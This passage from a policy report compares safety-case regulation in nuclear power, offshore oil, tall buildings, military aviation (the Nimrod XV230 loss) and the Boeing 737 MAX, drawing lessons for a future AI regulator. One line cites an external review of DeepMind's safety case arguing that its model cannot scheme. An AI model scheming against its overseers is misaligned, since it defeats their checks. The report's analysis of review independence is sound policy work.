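In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected to the control systems of the EPR, a nuclear reactor design. The safety systems were meant to work if the normal controls failed, but the regulators found the two were too closely connected. EDF and its partner AREVA changed the British design and added a backup safety system that does not depend on computers.

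The companies also had to calculate the reactor's risks. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* compares the results with the regulator's numerical levels, and notes that meeting the lower levels can support an ALARP argument but does not replace it.

In December 2011 the regulators gave interim acceptance with 31 unresolved issues, including the lessons of the Fukushima accident earlier that year. EDF and AREVA resolved them all, and the regulators accepted the design in December 2012, more than five years after the process began. The process led to a safer design, but acceptance did not authorise construction, and EDF still needed the permissions for Hinkley Point.

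Companies are now submitting designs for smaller reactors. According to ONR's annual report for 2025–26, the Rolls-Royce design had entered the third and final step of assessment, and GE Vernova Hitachi's had completed the second. In May 2026 the regulators set a two-year target for assessments, raised the entry requirements and agreed to make more use of foreign regulators' work (LNB News' *ONR, EA and NRW streamline new reactor approvals* (2026)). Using that work could save a lot of effort, but one regulator's mistake could spread to others.

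### Why the applicant can pay without choosing

ONR charges licensees and reactor designers for its work, so most of its money comes from the companies it regulates. This resembles the arrangement under California's SB 813, except that an operator that dislikes ONR's judgment cannot hire another regulator. ONR therefore doesn't lose future business when it makes an unfavourable decision.

If anything, charging for time creates the opposite incentive, since a regulator can bill more hours by asking more questions. A monopoly reviewer is therefore less likely to be lenient, but it could be slow and expensive. This risk is easier to manage than leniency, for instance with published deadlines and an outside check on charges, because applicants have good reason to complain about delays and high charges.

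The payments do not seem to protect the largest licensees from enforcement. ONR prosecuted the state-owned company Sellafield Ltd for cybersecurity failings, and a court fined it £332,500 in October 2024. The fine was tiny for a company that spends more than £2 billion a year, most of it public money. ONR more regularly sanctions licensees by supervising them more closely. In 2025–26 it put the Hartlepool power station under its strictest level of attention and returned the Devonport dockyard to the routine level.

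### The complaint of excessive caution

In 2025 the British government asked a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, why nuclear projects cost so much and took so long. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* partly blamed an "overly conservative, process-driven culture". It made 47 recommendations, including that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable, and that the defence nuclear safety regulator should merge with ONR.

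The Taskforce also wanted safety cases to be documents for the operator's own use again. It complained that they had become paperwork for regulatory approval, as investigators had after the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. This will be difficult to change as long as permission depends on the safety case, because applicants naturally write to satisfy the regulator.

ALARP can lead to too many safeguards because there is always another one to discuss, and each one looks cheap beside a reactor that costs billions. People also blame regulators for accidents but rarely for power stations that nobody builds. This amounts to leaving D, the harm from refusing, out of the decision rule given earlier in the report.

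The Taskforce blamed the government and industry as well as ONR for what it called a "systemic failure", according to World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*. Its interim report (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) described a "reluctance to challenge and debate" how to interpret "reasonably practicable". An operator may add a safeguard it considers pointless because arguing would take longer. This adds cost, but it is hard to tell how much of that cost comes from ONR's demands.

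ONR welcomed the final report and said it was ready to remove "any unnecessary burden from the regulatory framework, while maintaining rigorous safety standards", in a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. It has since made several changes:

- In February 2026 it welcomed nine principles for applying ALARP and the equivalent environmental test, which it had worked out with the government, the Environment Agency and industry (ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026)).
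- In June it replaced two guides for inspectors on safety cases with a single simpler one, described in ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).
- In July it proposed the regulatory focus level, which tells inspectors when to stop.

The government is adopting all the recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*).

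The regulatory focus level is the most direct answer to the Taskforce, though an operator's duty under the 1974 Act still applies below it. Whether ministers should set the tolerable risk is harder to judge. Elected politicians have a better claim than inspectors to decide what risk society should accept, but the same ministers want more reactors quickly. They would do less damage by setting a general limit in public than by intervening in a particular case, where ONR (2026) says in its corporate plan that its decisions must remain independent.

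### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and the fires killed 167 people. The platform had a permit system to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, but the crew had not been following it properly.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster, and Cullen found the inspection superficial. His report, published in 1990, made 106 recommendations. The most important was to require each operator to submit a safety case, because detailed rules could not anticipate every hazard on every platform. Cullen also wanted to take responsibility for offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. In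 1992, new regulations made it illegal, after a transition period, to operate a platform without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

Australia has a similar system, in which offshore operators must satisfy the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA) before they begin. The Australian Government (2024) tightened the rules so that operators must revise a safety case every five years, even if they have updated it in the meantime. They may also have to revise it if a control that the case identifies as critical to safety is lost or removed. The same changes introduced a scheme for discussing safety at the design stage, before operators make the expensive decisions.

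### How often NOPSEMA refuses

NOPSEMA publishes unusually good figures on its decisions. The table combines its figures for completed assessments, from *Annual Tables 2026* (2026), with its figures for acceptances, from *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*. The 2025 total comes from its *Quarterly Tables 2025*.

| Year | Safety cases assessed | Accepted | Not accepted |
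|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 67 | 56 | 11 (16%) |
| 2022 | 78 | 62 | 16 (21%) |
| 2023 | 114 | 95 | 19 (17%) |
| 2024 | 91 | 73 | 18 (20%) |
| 2025 | 113 | 93 | 20 (18%) |

Most of the safety cases NOPSEMA assesses are revisions of earlier ones. In 2025, it accepted 12 of 14 new cases and 81 of 99 revisions. NOPSEMA later lowered the number of revisions to 94 in its annual tables, which would slightly reduce the number of refusals. Acceptances include those with conditions, and the tables do not show how many cases NOPSEMA sent back for more work before deciding.

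A refusal rate of nearly one in five suggests that the review is more than a formality. The rate doesn't show whether NOPSEMA refuses the right cases, but operators know that a weak case may fail. In 2025 NOPSEMA also gave its first formal response on time for all 114 safety cases that were due one.

NOPSEMA continues to use the safety case after accepting it. In 2025 it ordered an operator to suspend drilling because the equipment for controlling the well did not meet the standard in the operator's own safety case. Between 2017 and March 2026, it took 139 enforcement actions on health and safety:

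- 86 notices to make improvements
- 25 general directions
- 12 prohibition notices
- 11 requests for a revised safety case
- 3 warnings that it intended to withdraw its acceptance of a safety case
- 2 briefs for prosecution

The yearly number fell from 32 in 2017 to 12 in 2025. Operators may have behaved better, or NOPSEMA may have become more lenient. It carried out 83 health and safety inspections in 2025, compared with 93 in 2017 and 135 in 2019, so fewer inspections may explain part of the fall.

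### Did accidents fall?

NOPSEMA describes the accident rate in 2025 as near a five-year low. That is correct, but over a longer period the picture is different. These rates, calculated from its annual tables, are per million hours worked:

| Type of incident | 2017–2020 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents causing death or serious injury | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Other injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days | 0.48 | 1.43 |
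| Oil or gas leaks of 1 to 300 kg | 1.51 | 0.93 |

Deaths and serious injuries barely changed, and less serious injuries roughly tripled. Leaks fell by more than a third, which matters more for a safety case than the injury figures because disasters like Piper Alpha begin with a leak.

Some of the later rise in injuries may also reflect better reporting. After NOPSEMA published record lows for 2017, Australian unions claimed that bullying and threats had kept workers from reporting incidents, according to Hunt's *Unions slam NOPSEMA safety report as unreliable*. If the unions were right, the earlier figures were too low. The Maritime Union also argued that NOPSEMA was not independent because the industry funded it. Some people will doubt a regulator that the industry pays for but does not choose, even if its incentives are much better than those in a competitive market for reviewers.

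These figures don't show what the safety case regime achieved, because it applied in every year of the table and there is no earlier period to compare. NOPSEMA also compares Australia with eight other countries and finds that Australia has fewer major injuries but more injuries that keep people off work. This comparison doesn't isolate the regime's effect either, because the countries count injuries differently and differ in much more than their approval rules.

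The absence of another Piper Alpha in British waters is only weak evidence that the 1992 regulations work. Suppose that, without them, a disaster on that scale would have happened once every 40 years on average. The chance of getting through the 38 years since 1988 without one would have been about 39%. Regulators can seldom prove that they prevented a rare catastrophe, and an AI regulator would have the same difficulty.

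NOPSEMA's investigations also show that a good safety case does not guarantee safe work. They repeatedly find that companies plan tasks badly, or that staff do not follow the permit system at the worksite. Similar failures occurred on Piper Alpha, and they still happen on platforms with accepted safety cases.

### Tall buildings and the queue for approval

After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR). Since October 2023, anyone building a block of flats in England at least 18 metres or seven storeys high has needed BSR's approval before starting, at a hold point called Gateway 2. Major work on existing towers also needs approval. BSR checks the design against the building regulations, a narrower review than a nuclear safety case, but owners must also write a safety case report once people live in the building.

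The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) is supposed to decide on a new building within 12 weeks unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. In the summer of 2025 the median approval took 43 weeks and only 39% of decisions were approvals. BSR then set up an Innovation Unit, a team of inspectors and engineers dedicated to new buildings. A year later the median was 22 weeks and the approval rate was 91% (Fire Safety Matters, *"Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%" reports Building Safety Regulator*, 2026).

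Other work improved more slowly. FIS (2026), a trade association for interior contractors, gives the figures for all applications between 11 May and 1 August 2026:

| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time for approval | Invalid or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | 45 | 91% | 22 weeks | 15 |
| Alterations to existing buildings | 166 | 77% | 32 weeks | 257 |
| Repairs to unsafe buildings | 110 | 85% | 34 weeks | 19 |
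| Hospitals | 19 | 84% | 24 weeks | 9 |
| Total | 340 | 82% | n/a | 300 |

The approval rate leaves out applications that BSR found invalid or that applicants withdrew. If these count as failures, only about 44% of applications succeeded. A regulator can raise its approval rate by turning incomplete applications away before a decision, so anyone comparing approval bodies needs both rates. Turning them away early can still be a good policy, because applicants can fix the problem and apply again sooner. Rejected applicants for new buildings in the second quarter of 2026 got their answer in a median of six weeks (Building Safety Regulator, 2026).

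The queue was still growing in the spring. Between 9 February and 1 May, BSR received 740 applications and closed 621, which left 1,367 open (Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026)). It would have had to close 19% more to keep the queue from growing. At the same pace, the open applications would have taken about 26 weeks to clear if no new ones had arrived.

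A shortage of reviewers explains only part of the delays. In *Building control approval application data* (January 2026), the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) blamed delays to repairs on both the quality of applications and its own use of resources. The Innovation Unit's results suggest that a specialised team helps a great deal, but applicants were also learning what BSR wanted and BSR had improved its guidance, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

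The delays did the most harm where buildings were already dangerous. In November 2025, decisions on repairs took 44 weeks, and BSR approved only 32% of the applications (Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data*). Some of these repairs were meant to remove flammable cladding from occupied buildings. While BSR reviewed the safety of the work, residents continued to live with the risk that Parliament had created BSR to reduce. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it put a new safeguard for a model already on sale in the same queue as a new model.

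Even BSR's improved pace would be too slow for frontier AI, because a 22-week review would take up most of the six months or so that a model might spend at the frontier. Developers would then press for exemptions or a weaker review, and the regulator would struggle to resist unless it had enough specialists before the approval requirement took effect.

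## The Nimrod aircraft and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A year earlier, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that badly underestimated the danger of such a fire. The independent adviser had supported the safety case without reading the reports it was based on. Critics cite the accident as evidence that safety cases lead people to look for reasons to approve a system instead of ways it could fail.

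Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air. The manufacturers created the danger in three steps. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit to the hot-air system in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* states that it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft broke that day.

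### What the authors got wrong

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, starting in 2001. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed the fleet, completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

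That record was weaker evidence than it sounded. If a fleet goes 30 years without a particular kind of accident, and the risk is constant, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that such accidents happen less often than about once every ten years (3/30 = 0.1 a year). The most likely cause involved the permanent refuelling equipment, which was only about 15 years old, so the limit for that cause was about once every five years.

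The assumption also meant that nobody checked basic facts. The aviation authority's manual lists several false statements in the safety case:

| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some was missing or in poor condition |
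| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, one leak per million hours would mean one leak a century. Even if the estimate applied to each coupling and every aircraft had 100 of them, there would have been one leak a year, not the 26 or so that ground crews were dealing with. The flying hours and the number of couplings are invented, but with any plausible figures the estimate seems too low to have come from someone who had asked the mechanics.

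Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrod's home base took part in writing the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. The full version was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE site.

### How the ministry came to accept it

BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups. BAE had therefore recorded the hazard that probably killed the crew, but had not properly assessed it.

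At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work. The review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, the ministry signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session.

The project team could have discovered the gaps by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it had given the job to a relatively junior employee with little supervision. The team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". Before it finished, a hot-air duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in November 2004. The rupture was a defeater for any claim that the ducts were reliable, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call".

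QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the most important handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports.

### Which kind of independence failed

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE and worked for the ministry, so it was organisationally and, for this job, financially independent of the manufacturer. Its failure was that it did not read the reports, although nobody had denied it access to them. This left it no better informed than an adviser that could not get them.

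QinetiQ also depended financially on the ministry, which wanted the safety case finished. The ministry supplied about 57% of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, mostly for work awarded without competition, according to an official report quoted by The Register (2007). This gave QinetiQ a reason not to raise objections. The review calls QinetiQ's approach "lax and compliant", but the executive summary does not attribute this to money.

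The ministry's own arrangements were worse. One project team kept the aircraft flying, wrote the last part of the safety case and accepted the result, so the applicant and the approval body were largely the same people. The team was also under pressure to save money, because the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% over about five years. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes how these demands took managers' attention away from safety. A more diligent adviser might have caught the errors, but someone outside the team also needed the power to reject the safety case.

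Haddon-Cave's inquiry did not have much formal independence either. Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it had no statutory powers, worked in ministry premises and borrowed some ministry staff, but thinks its conclusions leave no doubt about its independence. Formal arrangements therefore predict a reviewer's conduct only roughly, though a regulator would be unwise to rely on a reviewer to act independently without formal independence.

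### What happened to the fleet and the people responsible

After the accident, the RAF suspended air-to-air refuelling and stopped using some of the Nimrod's hot-air systems, according to AINonline (2008). In May 2008 a coroner recommended that the ministry ground the fleet until it was safe. The armed forces minister, Bob Ainsworth, refused, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod families slam government*. Haddon-Cave later said that the coroner had misunderstood ALARP. In March 2009 the ministry grounded Nimrods to replace hot-air ducts and fuel seals. The Nimrod has since left service, and the government cancelled its planned replacement in 2010.

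The review held BAE and the project team substantially responsible for the failure of the safety case, and QinetiQ partly responsible. It also criticised ten people by name. BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ promised to learn from the report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

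Nobody stood trial on criminal charges. The ministry paid the widows £15 million in compensation and moved two of the officers to posts without safety responsibilities. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that by March 2011 military investigators thought they had enough evidence to charge Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team. But Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* reports that he never faced even disciplinary action. A victim's mother told Owen's newspaper that Baber had answered "no comment" to every question, and that BAE employees had sent investigators identical letters declining to help. BAE said its employees had no legal obligation to take part.

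The most lasting consequence was the Military Aviation Authority, which the government agreed in December 2009 to create. It regulates all British military aircraft and is separate from the teams that buy and maintain them. It is still part of the Ministry of Defence, so it is not independent of the organisation that pays for and flies the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the services write them with help from crews and mechanics, and rename them "risk cases". These differ from the third-party risk cases that Buhl and colleagues suggested for AI. He also wanted the regulator to own each risk case. That would have solved the outsourcing problem but made the regulator partly responsible for a document it was supposed to judge.

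### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) argues that asking engineers to prove a system safe invites confirmation bias, because they look for evidence that supports the conclusion and explain away the rest. She thinks reviewers should try to show the system is unsafe.

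The false statement that the duct is hot only during engine start illustrates the difference. An engineer looking for reasons why a fire won't happen might welcome it and move on, while one looking for ways a fire could start would ask when the duct is hot in flight, which any crew member could have told them.

Confirmation bias can mislead a reviewer even when every piece of evidence is genuine. Suppose an analysis of a hazard comes out favourable 90% of the time if the system is safe and 20% of the time if it is dangerous. A reviewer who starts at even odds and sees one favourable analysis, chosen before its result was known, should become 82% confident that the system is safe. Now suppose the applicant runs ten independent analyses and submits only a favourable one. A dangerous system would produce at least one favourable result 89% of the time, so the reviewer should be only about 53%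 confident. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a reviewer needs to know what the applicant left out.

Leveson also thinks the bias spreads to the regulator, which begins to think like the people presenting the evidence. Andrew Rae summarises this point in *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in reply why civil aviation did not suffer badly from the same problem, since company engineers there approve designs on the regulator's behalf. The first Boeing 737 MAX crash, four years later, made that comparison less reassuring.

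A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the list, knew companies that made the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no difference in how assessors approached them. If this one person's impression is right, the bias comes from letting the applicant present the evidence, and abolishing safety cases would not remove it.

Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Many defenders of safety cases accept much of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible objection, but they reject the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. That is a fair defence of the method in general,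 although BAE wrote the Nimrod's safety case about 30 years after the aircraft entered service.

### Fallacies and missing evidence

Other safety cases have had faults similar to those in the Nimrod safety case. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, witnesses described railway safety cases that outside consultants had written mainly to satisfy the regulations. Auditors checked the paperwork but seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

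Tim Kelly of the University of York described several kinds of bad argument in a 2008 article, which the aviation authority's manual summarises. In an "apologetic" safety case, engineers discover a problem too late to redesign the system, so they excuse it with whatever evidence they have. In other safety cases, engineers claim in a diagram that they have acceptably dealt with every identified hazard, and cite the hazard log as proof. The Nimrod's log listed 40% of the hazards as still open.

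Inquiries and experienced engineers can show that these fallacies occur, but not how often. They mostly examine systems after something has gone wrong, so they rarely review good safety cases.

Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is also scarce. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) explains that industries use them mainly where accidents are severe but rare, which makes it hard to collect statistically meaningful data. Researchers have often studied opinions instead. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), for example, reports interviews with nine practitioners about benefits and difficulties. Such interviews can suggest ways to improve safety cases, but they can't show that safety cases prevent accidents.

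*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in an assurance argument would give trustworthy results in practice. Researchers who propose such methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer, and seldom run a controlled experiment or test the method on past cases.

Defenders reply that other safety methods have the same problem. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace safety cases with another untested method, but it doesn't show that regulators should make applicants pay for them. Researchers could measure part of the benefit by planting known errors in safety cases, giving the cases to teams that use different review methods, and counting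 the errors each team finds.

### Whether better methods would have saved XV230

One reply to Leveson is to build the search for faults into the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method that reviewers later applied to DeepMind's safety case, tells engineers to record every defeater they consider and how they answered it. It also tells them to write counter-cases against their own top claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls this a powerful way to counter confirmation bias in a safety case's authors.

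For the Nimrod, a counter-case might have started with the claim that fuel could reach the duct while it was hot. To rebut it, BAE would have had to show that the fuel couldn't get there, that the duct was cold, or that the crew could put out the fire. All three answers would have failed if anyone had checked them against the aircraft. However, a company that expected the answer to be "safe anyway" could have written a feeble counter-case and dismissed it. The method works much better if the counter-case comes from somebody else who gains nothing from approval, which is close to what Leveson wants.

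Some defenders of safety cases rely on hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways a system can fail before anyone argues that it is safe. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) says this reduces confirmation bias because the analysts' goal is to find hazards. Hazard analysis would not have been enough for the Nimrod, because BAE had listed hazard H73 but nobody had to resolve it before the ministry accepted the safety case.

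Another criticism is that a long argument can obscure a simple rule. *DesCert* (2022) observes that the Nimrod safety case drew attention away from the need to keep fuel and sources of ignition apart. An inspector who checked the aircraft against that rule might have done better than the people who wrote the safety case. But the manufacturers had introduced all three design flaws before safety cases became compulsory for military aircraft in 2002, so the earlier system had also failed to stop them. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident, and he still called the method "invaluable" in 2017.

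He and other defenders put much of the blame on the ministry's culture. A 1998 review had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people, and officials dismissed this as "crew-room level" comment. Money and attention then became scarcer. These conditions explain why the work was so poor, but they only partly defend the method. The safety cases that most need checking come from organisations under pressure to cut costs or meet deadlines, so a method that works only in a healthy organisation gives a regulator little protection.

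Creating an independent regulator did not fully solve the problem of paperwork. The Military Aviation Authority later found that safety cases were too often just collections of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to the claim of safety. It responded by issuing clearer guidance and taking part at key stages of a programme before an aircraft enters service.

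## Boeing 737 MAX and review delegated to the applicant

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner before anyone can sell it, but it lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor was faulty. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development without redoing the safety assessment, and the FAA officials who approved the pilots' manual did not know about the change.

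### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

Certification of a new design runs roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer applies and agrees with the FAA which safety rules apply.
2. It submits plans for showing that the design complies with each rule.
3. The FAA keeps some of the decisions on compliance and delegates the rest.
4. The manufacturer's engineers analyse and test the design, and the FAA or its delegates decide whether it complies.
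5. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so reviewers had to reassess only the parts that had changed or were affected by the changes.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on changed aircraft. But the rule dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes and with how pilots would cope with them.

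The FAA has delegated work to industry for more than 50 years. Under a programme it set up in 2005, a manufacturer runs a unit of "authorised representatives", who act for the FAA but remain the company's employees. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. It later delegated more of them, as well as safety documents on MCAS that it had originally kept.

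Authorised representatives have excellent access to information but no financial or organisational independence. A Boeing representative who objects might damage his or her career, much as a private reviewer under California's plan might lose a client. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". Boeing's procedures also discouraged representatives from going to the FAA by requiring them to try to settle questions inside the unit first and to submit a summary of any conversation with an FAA engineer.

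### The original assessment of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots seldom make.

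Aviation engineers classify a failure by its consequences. The usual limits on its probability per flight hour are one in 100,000 for a "major" failure, one in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. A single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

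These classifications relied on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. In the version that the FAA certified, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. After a little over nine seconds, it would reach that version's limit of 2.5 degrees.

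In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". This was evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, though it came from one pilot in one test. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Boeing says it had no duty to share the documents.

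The FAA was also at fault, because the four-second figure came from its own guidance for test flights, in which pilots know what is about to go wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figure. It cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

### The change in March 2016

During flight tests, Boeing discovered that the MAX also handled unacceptably when close to a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved extending MCAS to deal with this. MCAS could then move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from 0.6.

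Engineers made the change by adding low-speed values to a table in Revision D of the software requirements. Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented analysis of risks or failures in MCAS after Revision C.

Boeing had reasons for leaving the assessment alone:

- It considered high speed the more critical case, so it thought the existing analysis covered low speed as well.
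- It thought repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the stabiliser after each.
- Its analysis of the sensors covered only the worst case, in which one stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated this as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

The third and most instructive reason is that Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of faults. It therefore missed that MCAS had made a fault in one sensor much more dangerous, even though such a fault is more likely than a fault in both.

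Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later told the House committee that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how slowly the test pilot had reacted. He said he had relied on his engineers. Barrett and colleagues propose testing whether decision-makers understand a safety case, in order to catch this kind of ignorance.

Some of those engineers had noticed the weaknesses. An authorised representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about false readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, although a pilot could end up in "a large mistrim". Delegation had put a reviewer close enough to the design to see the danger, but Boeing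 did not properly follow up these concerns and the representative did not pass them to the FAA.

### What the FAA's engineers were told

In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. An authorised representative agreed with the decision.

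Boeing also had a large financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator for the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a letter to the committee, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had called it new. That can be true even if the FAA did not understand what MCAS could do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that Boeing had spread the information over many documents and given it to disconnected groups. The FAA also received the hazard analysis late, and only as a summary that left out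 important assumptions. Boeing never updated its certification plans to describe the low-speed version.

Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, and the officials responsible learned about the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

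Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The technical review, which was not a party document, supports its main points about the outdated assessment and the scattered information. The review team also believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have made the design safer. That is plausible but uncertain, because FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions, including lightning protection on the 787.

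### The crashes and the grounding

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

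In November, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for a runaway stabiliser, but did not mention MCAS. An FAA analysis the following month estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after four false activations of MCAS, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March.

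The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) lists problems including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of control it had over the stabiliser. The new software compares both sensors, activates once per event and cannot overpower the pilot. The FAA also required simulator training.

### The defence of delegation

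The main argument for delegation is that the manufacturer employs most of the people who understand its aircraft. If the FAA did all the work itself, it would need many more specialists, and Boeing could often pay them better. Most aviation authorities delegate for this reason.

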